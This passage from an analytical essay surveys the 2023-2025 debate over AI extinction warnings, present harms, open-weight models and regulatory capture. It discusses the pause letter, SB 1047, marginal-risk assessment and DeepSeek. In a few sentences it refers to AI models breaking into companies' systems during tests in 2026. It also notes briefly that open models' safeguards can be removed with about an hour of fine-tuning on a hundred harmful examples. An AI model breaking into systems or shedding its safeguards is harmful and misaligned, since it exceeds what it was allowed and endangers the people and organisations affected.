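According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The paper's four listed authors replied on 31 March 2023 in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, which they had proposed themselves, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

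They named three continuing harms that they said the letter did not address: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproducing prejudice and polluting public information, and power concentrating in a few hands. This was a little unfair, since the signatories did worry about propaganda and unelected technology leaders. But they wrote mostly about what more powerful systems might bring, and had no proposal for the people who label data or filter disturbing output.

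Gebru and three colleagues wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for what their products generate. They rejected the idea that society's only choice was how fast to build ever larger models. They did not want academics to make the decisions about AI, because they thought most AI academics depended on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted a say for immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, gig workers, and people traumatised by filtering AI output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

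Other researchers resented the suggestion that the alarm was new. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for many years before Hinton spoke up. They counted environmental harm among these risks, citing an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, accepts that recent progress may have raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but argues that a "rogue human" using AI could do the same kinds of harm much sooner. This is a good reason to work on misuse first. It gives less support to someone concerned about biased hiring tools, because a rogue human with a powerful model is also a speculative future danger.

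### The distraction argument

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that the doomsday story fuels a race between nations, helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation, and lets a few executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from this editorial and similar remarks in the press. It has two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from real harms. For each effect they considered whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone:

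| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear | Not necessarily, since money could go to both kinds of risk |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly. Academics and campaigners are prominent too | Their existing wealth and power explain it better | Possibly, but fear of extinction also strengthens the case for regulation |
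| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics, such as restrictive agreements with staff | To some extent, if they played down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence contradicts it | In principle |

They conclude that the first premise is largely unsupported. They also reject the second, because concern about one AI risk can increase concern about another. They acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend time cleaning the training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction.

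The third row of the table is the least convincing. Swoboda and colleagues cite an apology from Google's chief executive for biased images, and a complaint that OpenAI used agreements to stop employees reporting safety risks to regulators. Neither shows what companies ask of lawmakers. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing requirement that would exempt the models then on sale, which is close to what the critics describe. But he was not arguing for self-regulation, so his testimony also counts against part of the second row.

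The philosopher Huw Price criticized the *Nature* editorial on different grounds, first in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and then in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The second paper argues that the editors ignored a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

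Price suggests that the limit on risk from a technology that might kill everyone should be at least as strict as the one for commercial flying, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside therefore needs to be almost certain that it's tiny, whereas showing that it isn't tiny is enough to justify taking it seriously. Price thinks the editors could not have had that certainty when scientists such as Stuart Russell disagreed with them, and calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

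Most published estimates are far above this threshold of one in 10 million. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent is 38,000 times as high. But the "1 in X" wording, which made answers nearly a million times lower, would turn 5 per cent into about one in 20 million, which is below the threshold. Price's rule doesn't show which number to trust. It also covers only whether to take a risk seriously, so a government that accepts it still has to decide how to divide its budget. Price advises considering both kinds of risk together, because present decisions may limit future ones.

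Some people on both sides agree that present harms deserve attention. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that a danger of doomsday is no reason to stop discussing present harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and other sceptics of superintelligence, recommends concentrating on current problems such as military misuse, partly because that would also reduce longer-term dangers. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, want policymakers to concentrate on accountability instead of AGI.

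### What extinction headlines do to public concern

One part of the distraction argument, that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, is easy to test by experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in all, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

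They divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One set presented AI as a catastrophic threat, another described its immediate harms to society, and the third described its benefits. The fourth group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated the risks and benefits of AI.

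In the first study, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI was of causing various harms. They came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately. In June they put all the questions to 4,800 more Americans.

The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines. The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The team adjusted the *p* values because it tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

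| Rating | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.25 (*p* = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

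The extinction headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, though the increase was clearer on the five-point scale than on a ten-point version used in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. If anything, participants in the first study became slightly more worried about those harms too.

Only the last row suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The June study, with a larger group of Americans, did not find this difference. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably treat the evidence on impact as mixed, though the June study had no British participants and so could not show whether the headlines had affected British readers differently.

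Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They also rated the impact of the two as about equal. Price's argument depends on extinction being incomparably worse than other harms. Either the participants disagreed, or a ten-point scale could not record the difference.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers indifferent to bias or job losses, but they did not test the effect of years of coverage. The participants also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Foundations and ministers have to choose between harms, because grant money and places at meetings are limited.

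### Money, laws and invitations

There is little evidence on whether fear of extinction has drawn funding away from AI ethics. Swoboda and colleagues point out that internet searches about AI ethics held steady or grew as this fear spread, and that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. But they give no totals, and an organisation whose budget grew might have received more if donors had not become interested in extinction. Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that Google moved 90 per cent of its Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, to another department. This may have been a loss for AI ethics, but nothing in the report suggests that fear of extinction was the reason.

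Legislation gives the distraction argument less support. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He objected partly that the vetoed bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might do as much damage. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as an example of attention to present harms, because it dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. But at a Stanford workshop that November, the philosopher Seth Lazar said the order had taken an existential risk approach. Each was describing part of a long document, so counting laws for one side or the other can mislead.

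Swoboda and colleagues concede that Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 emphasized existential risk. They think this is natural for a meeting about global problems and compare it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of local air pollution. The comparison assumes that present harms are local, but companies train models on data from many countries and hire people in poor countries to label it. Judging by their names, not every later meeting kept the emphasis. France called its February 2025 meeting in the same series the AI Action Summit.

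Governments also disagreed about what AI safety meant. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, told Albergotti that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow the field to technical problems with future systems. The American government's definition included consumer fraud, young people's mental health and the surveillance of workers. The critics' complaint about priorities was therefore more accurate about the British government than the American one.

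Neither Swoboda and colleagues nor Hoes and Gilardi counted the people invited to advise governments. Executives were prominent in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues observe that executives have long dominated policy in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down.

### Who decides what counts as danger

The second complaint could be justified even if nobody had been distracted. In July 2023 Lazar and Nelson published "AI safety on whose terms?" in the journal *Science*. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarizes it as a case against a narrowly technical approach. Lazar and Nelson wanted more "sociotechnical" work, which studies an AI system together with the institutions, incentives and people around it. On this view, a perfectly reliable system might still be unsafe if its owner used it to gain power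 "at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy".

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair were different projects and needed different names. He suspected that people who studied bias wanted to broaden the term "AI safety" to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also preferred people to name the specific harm they meant. Albergotti adds a political reason for keeping the subjects apart. If the same officials handled both bioweapons and the ethnic diversity of AI-generated images, opponents of the diversity work might damage support for the bioweapons work. Nelson replied that safety work at universities and technology companies had always been broad, and that the other side wanted to change the definition.

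As Yudkowsky says, a clear division of labour would help people do the work, but it doesn't settle which part is called safety, and that matters when governments name and fund institutes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how some researchers explicitly accept a broad definition of the field, but some researchers and organisations still treat it as mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems.

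Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied how the people behind that narrower sense became a community. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) summarize Ahmed's account in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. Many members of the community have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They discuss ideas on their own online forums, one of which admits only contributors its moderators consider expert. Their forecasts motivate the research and attract recruits. They work at AI companies or at non-profits with effective altruist funding, and they offer large prizes. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* says their ideas drive much of today's research and policymaking. Organising in this way helped them spread their ideas quickly but made it hard for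 outsiders to take part.

At the same workshop, Marie-Therese Png of the University of Oxford argued that a few companies and governments have enough power to rely on cheap labour from the global South while leaving its people out when they assess AI systems. She did not think inviting more people would be enough, because the exploitation could continue. She wanted affected communities to help design and govern AI and to have a say in what counts as a risk, but admitted that it was unclear who could speak for them.

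Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that the idea of a worst case varies by culture because it depends on what people mean by intelligence. A view informed by the African philosophy of Ubuntu, for example, would differ from that of American developers. They also describe a less dramatic worst case, in which governments cannot agree on rules that everyone has reason to accept, so rich countries and their companies write the rules and the global South becomes a "legislative periphery". People there would have to live with foreign systems and rules, and their own ways of describing the harm might not count as knowledge. Gwagwa and Mollema want a UN agreement on the main harms and benefits and on common standards, but would let countries keep their own laws.

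Human extinction would be a disaster in any culture, so their point about the worst case does not apply to it. It applies better to the other kind of existential risk, the loss of humanity's prospects, because people have to decide what those prospects should be. Their concern about rules also fits some plans for confining AI, such as Forethought's international project, which nine rich countries would found.

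### Whether the warnings are advertisements

The third complaint is that warning about a product's terrible power also advertises that power to customers and investors. Gebru and colleagues objected that exaggerated language leads people to trust chatbots uncritically and to blame the machine for what its makers did. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender called the promises AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 "toothless voluntary commitments" that hinted at an apocalypse instead of dealing with real risks.

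Companies might well gain from such warnings, although Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings had increased investment. But a company can profit from a true warning, and many of the people who gave this one, such as Hinton and the professors who signed the extinction statement, had nothing to sell. The claim that the powerful systems were imaginary has aged worst. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 show that concern about what these systems can do was more than a sales pitch, though they do not show that the executives were sincere in 2023.

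In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a deeper explanation, which they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, argues that the ideas behind much of the effort to build AGI descend from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, which wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres say that racist and other discriminatory attitudes from that movement remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces both AI's enthusiasts and its "doomers" to the TESCREAL movements.

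An argument's origin does not determine whether it is sound. None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions eugenics or assumes longtermism, and someone who cared only about people now alive could accept them all. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against attributing bad intentions to the founders of AI safety and against assuming that everyone in the field is a committed longtermist. The history matters more to the question of what a good future would be, because the people building AGI often claim to know what would benefit all of humanity.

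The paper's practical advice is also less hostile to people who warn of extinction than its historical account is. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of attempting AGI, because engineers can develop safety procedures for such systems. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, emphasizes that AGI has no defined applications. Aguirre, who runs the institute that organized the pause letter, similarly wants companies to sell powerful tools instead of pursuing AGI.

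### Attempts to join the two fields

Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the divide between the two groups in *Mind the Gap!*, analysing 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations took place within one field, and 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. The division is not complete, since just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report a complaint from the safety side that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to implement.

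Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how papers on AI ethics and AI safety treat each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had an AI model score how much each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. The model placed 95.4 per cent of the papers in a category they call disengagement. Only 32 papers confronted the other field outright, about 26 of them from ethics and six from safety.

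Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a refusal to talk, but they also score a paper as disengaged if it is simply about another subject, such as making an image classifier tolerate noisy data. The scores were also uncertain. The researchers at first agreed only moderately with the AI model's scores, and agreement became substantial after they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores.

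Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) had already argued for a broader idea of AI safety in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They say that tying safety to extinction excludes researchers who come to the field for other reasons, gives the public a false idea of it, and makes people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common type was systems failing on noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on existential risk.

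This result came partly from their method. They searched for words such as "robust", which engineers use about all kinds of software, and left out the forums where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. The review shows that safety has long included ordinary engineering, but it cannot show how much of the work described as AI safety is about extinction.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew the most direct link between the two fields at the Stanford workshop, as Valenzuela and Harding recount. He and Simon Zhuang had studied Russell's problem of omitted variables and showed that, under mild assumptions, the optimizer eventually makes a person arbitrarily worse off. Hadfield-Menell then supposed that each variable mattered to a different person. By the same mathematics, anyone whose interests the designers leave out ends up worse off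 than before, rather than only missing the benefits.

An argument for taking loss of control seriously thus becomes an argument for including more people. Audience members doubted how well this argument describes real systems, because it assumes that the things people value are independent. If improving one person's situation also tends to improve another's, leaving someone out may do much less harm.

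Two projects presented there tried to include more people in practice. Researchers at Google DeepMind held discussions with women and members of three ethnic minorities in the United States about how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a model. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed slightly less bias. But in both cases the company ran the process, and nobody outside the United States took part.

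Researchers have continued to look for common ground. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* lists projects where the two groups' aims overlap, and a professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, now covers both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 papers that combined the two fields. About three in ten of these dealt with moral reasoning, often by using a technique from safety research to decide whose values a system should follow. None dealt with making systems robust against attack, which was the subject of a fifth of the papers they classed as disengaged.

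## Replies from open-model developers and academics, 2023 to 2025

While researchers of present harms argued about priorities, other critics feared losing the ability to build or study advanced AI. They included companies that publish their models, investors in start-ups, and academics who need a model's parameters for their research. They thought warnings of extinction would lead to rules that only the largest companies could meet. The case for spreading AI widely is older than those warnings. OpenAI was among the first to make it, though these critics later accused the company of lobbying against the idea.

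### Openness before 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion. Its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely". Elon Musk, a co-founder, said that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest.

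People who worked on AI safety disagreed about this from the start (Krakovna, *Clopen AI*, 2016). The fullest early analysis was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If every laboratory published its code and ideas promptly, the leaders would differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race would be closer. If a system needs six more months of safety work once it is otherwise finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a rival a month behind cannot. The same is true if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

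Openness also makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits. But Bostrom thought influence might pass to whoever already owned the most computers rather than to ordinary people. He favoured publishing safety methods and letting outsiders supervise a project's plans, but was much less sure about publishing everything.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld it because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The EFF, a digital rights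 group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at danger without providing evidence.

OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model that November. In a survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to go ahead with the full release. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although researchers had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda.

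By 2022 some developers wanted to give more people a say in decisions about AI, as well as access to the models. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) complained that a handful of companies controlled the technology and proposed that large groups of members vote on projects through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. They worked for a company that sold such tools, but they openly acknowledged the drawbacks. For example, a group that discovered a technique that might lead to AGI would have to tell every voter, and any of them could leak it.

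### The case against the warnings

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was the best-known opponent of their warnings. In September 2023 he told a Senate committee that it was better to develop AI openly than "behind closed doors by a handful of companies". He argued in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) that outsiders who can examine a model will find its faults sooner, and that businesses and researchers could use tools they could never afford to build. He acknowledged that not every model can or should be open.

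On social media that October, he told Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell more bluntly that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. DailyAI quotes his claim that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Regulatory capture happens when regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. He wrote that if the attempt succeeded, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet".

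LeCun worked for Meta, which had published its Llama 2 model that summer. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that Meta might have wanted to make Llama a standard for other companies to build on, as Google did with its Android phone software, and then sell services around it. The article also says LeCun could have worked anywhere and probably meant what he said.

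Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a similar accusation in December 2023 in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He said large companies were exaggerating the danger to get licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He also accused non-profits of inventing "phantoms" to raise money.

Ng based his proposal on the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could go into a faulty medical device, so governments regulate the device. Ng wanted them to regulate AI the same way, with stricter rules for products that reach more people. A system still under test in a data centre would face little regulation because nobody outside could use it yet. This is the proposal's weak point, because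 the models that broke into companies' systems in 2026 did so during tests.

Unlike most critics of the extinction argument, Ng put numbers on it. He described one way AI might wipe out humanity within a century and estimated the chance of each step:

- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves killing everyone: 0.1 per cent.
- No other leading system detects it and helps to stop it: 1 per cent.
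- It gains the means to kill everyone: 1 per cent.

Multiplying these gives one in 10 million, which is also the limit Huw Price borrowed from commercial flying. Ng offered the figures as an illustration and called his assumptions debatable. The first rests on his view that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law, but a system can know this and still break it. The second assumes that other AI systems would catch a rogue system. Bostrom had pointed out that systems built from the same code might share the same flaw, and that openness makes shared code more likely. Raising the first figure to 10 per cent and the second to 50 per cent gives one in 2,000.

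Both men signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which appeared around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and gathered more than 1,800 signatures. It concedes that people can abuse open models, but says the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls the idea that only tight corporate control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

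The signatories had different reasons for wanting openness. Alondra Nelson and Joy Buolamwini had studied AI's present harms. Arthur Mensch ran Mistral, a French company that published its models, and Anjney Midha worked for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They also disagreed about regulation. Ng opposed rules for the technology itself, whereas Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wanted binding rules that included openness as a principle.

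### Testing the charge of capture

In the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, compared campaigners for AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition (Andreessen, 2023). The "Baptists" among them sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining America, while the "bootleggers" stood to get rich by selling it illegally. A sincere campaign can therefore serve someone else's business, but the comparison doesn't show that the campaigners are wrong, since alcohol did do harm.

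A claim of regulatory capture requires evidence that companies sought a rule, that the rule would hurt their rivals more than themselves, and that lawmakers wrote it to suit them. Altman's May 2023 request for a licensing agency is evidence that one company sought such a rule, though Fortune noted that he also said he opposed regulatory capture. Congress never created the agency, so a better test is how companies behaved when a legislature came close to binding them.

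California's legislature passed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, submit to outside audits, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. They would not have needed a licence, but the state's attorney general could have sued those who failed to comply.

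If the companies that warned of extinction had wanted regulation to keep out competitors, they might have been expected to support it. Most did not:

| Company or group | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, preferring federal rules |
| Google | Opposed |
| Meta | Opposed, partly to protect open models |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
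| xAI (Elon Musk) | Musk supported it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Raised objections on behalf of open-source developers |

Mozilla (2024) warned of serious harm to open-source AI from California's bill SB 1047. At first, the bill's thresholds would have exempted nearly all open-source developers. Meta's largest open model that summer had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the bill's compute threshold. The worry was more reasonable for later models, because a developer that publishes its model's parameters cannot monitor how others use them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

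OpenAI's record is evidence against the simple version of the charge. It asked for licences in 2023 and opposed a weaker measure, SB 1047, a year later. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous". A company might still prefer federal rules because it expects more influence over them. But companies can also capture regulation by blocking it, which describes the defeat of SB 1047 at least as well. Russell had made this opposite accusation in 2023, saying, according to Fortune, that technology companies had lulled governments into inaction by claiming for decades that regulation stifles innovation.

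Large companies were on both sides of the argument about openness. *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) described a coalition that the two companies formed to promote openness. Mistral lobbied for lighter treatment in the European Union's AI Act. If a financial interest discredits a warning, it also discredits reassurance from people who invest in start-ups or publish models. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely, in a post quoted in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023). Motives are a reason to look for independent evidence, and some academics had proposed a way to collect it for open models.

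### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to what people could already do without it. For example, an open model might accurately describe a dangerous virus, but so might a library. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating this extra risk and applied them to the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

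| Step | What to establish | Finding software flaws, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Hackers, small groups or states search automatically for flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Attackers already have automatic tools, and need only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now | Several layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws |
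| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | No known successful attacks; the closed ChatGPT spotted the same flaw as the open Llama 2 |
| 5. New defences | How easily people could respond | Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws first |
| 6. Uncertainty | What would change the answer | Defenders might lose their better access to tools, or stronger models might favour attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues judged this risk low. Using the same steps, they judged the risk from faked sexual images of real people considerable. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but open image models let people without skill make them of a particular person, and there were many documented victims. These models can run on a laptop or phone, so nobody can realistically withdraw them, though websites can remove versions built to make such images.

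They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly covered some steps. A study of biological weapons, for instance, never compared open models with information on the internet. They said these gaps did not make the studies wrong.

The method has held up better than some of its results. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which AI gave people little more help with biological attacks than the internet did. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help with such attacks. The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumption in step 6, which is much less safe after the break-ins of 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

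Small marginal risks can also add up to a large one over many releases. If each of ten releases makes an attack 5 per cent easier than the one before, the attack ends up 63 per cent easier, although no single decision looks reckless. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 had this weakness, because its baseline was a model it had published three months earlier.

Kapoor and colleagues left out AI takeover, calling the scenarios speculative, so their method covers misuse but not loss of control. It also doesn't weigh risks against benefits, which they describe separately. Researchers need parameters to study how models work, and they can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after its owner retires it. Open models also let more people decide what a model should refuse to do. But open models do little to reduce the concentration of chip-making, and many developers who publish parameters keep their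 training data secret.

### What publication makes permanent

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the main case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open software had done much good but thought that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. They argued that developers could pursue many of the same benefits in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected researchers access.

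Their argument relies on two facts that Klyman and Piliero also stress: published parameters are almost impossible to contain, and users can remove a model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues accept both. In March 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and someone leaked it almost immediately. When Stability AI published an image model in 2022, people quickly bypassed its filter and made pornography with it. Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that about an hour of training on one chip, using a hundred harmful examples, was enough to make several open language models comply with dangerous requests.

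Users can sometimes use prompts to get past the safeguards on closed models, and some companies let customers retrain them. But a company can repair a closed model or withdraw it. A developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but it can't take back a model once it is published. This favours waiting when the possible harm is very large and the evidence is poor, though not indefinitely, because researchers and small companies lose something every year they are without the model.

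The US government considered both arguments in 2024. In March, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged it to be very cautious about regulating the publication of models. In July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, recommended against restricting the open models then available. It assessed the models' marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

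### Andreessen's account of the White House

In December 2024, on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly*, Andreessen gave a different account of the same administration. He said that officials he met that spring had told him not to fund AI start-ups. By his account, they expected two or three large companies to build AI, closely controlled by the government and protected from competitors. When he objected that universities everywhere taught the mathematics behind AI, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again.

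This is one side's account of a private conversation. Andreessen did not name the officials, and by then he was supporting Donald Trump, whose party had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. The remark about physics has some basis, because since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created. But within months of the meetings he described, the NTIA advised against restricting open models, and the executive order required large developers to report to the government without limiting their number. An official could have said what Andreessen remembers without describing the administration's policy. His account is better evidence of why investors were alarmed than of a plan to create a monopoly.

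### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's much weaker Llama 2 series had cost about $6 million in 2023.

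DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 1047, and the training cost was far below $100 million. The bill would therefore not have covered one of the most capable open models in the world, even if DeepSeek had been based in California.

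Supporters of open models could now argue that American restrictions would not keep powerful models from the public, because people would download Chinese ones. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. The company published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 that August. But R1 also weakened an argument LeCun had made to the Senate, that by sharing its models America would improve them faster than its adversaries could build on them. DeepSeek had retrained versions of Meta's Llama on R1's output and released them with R1.

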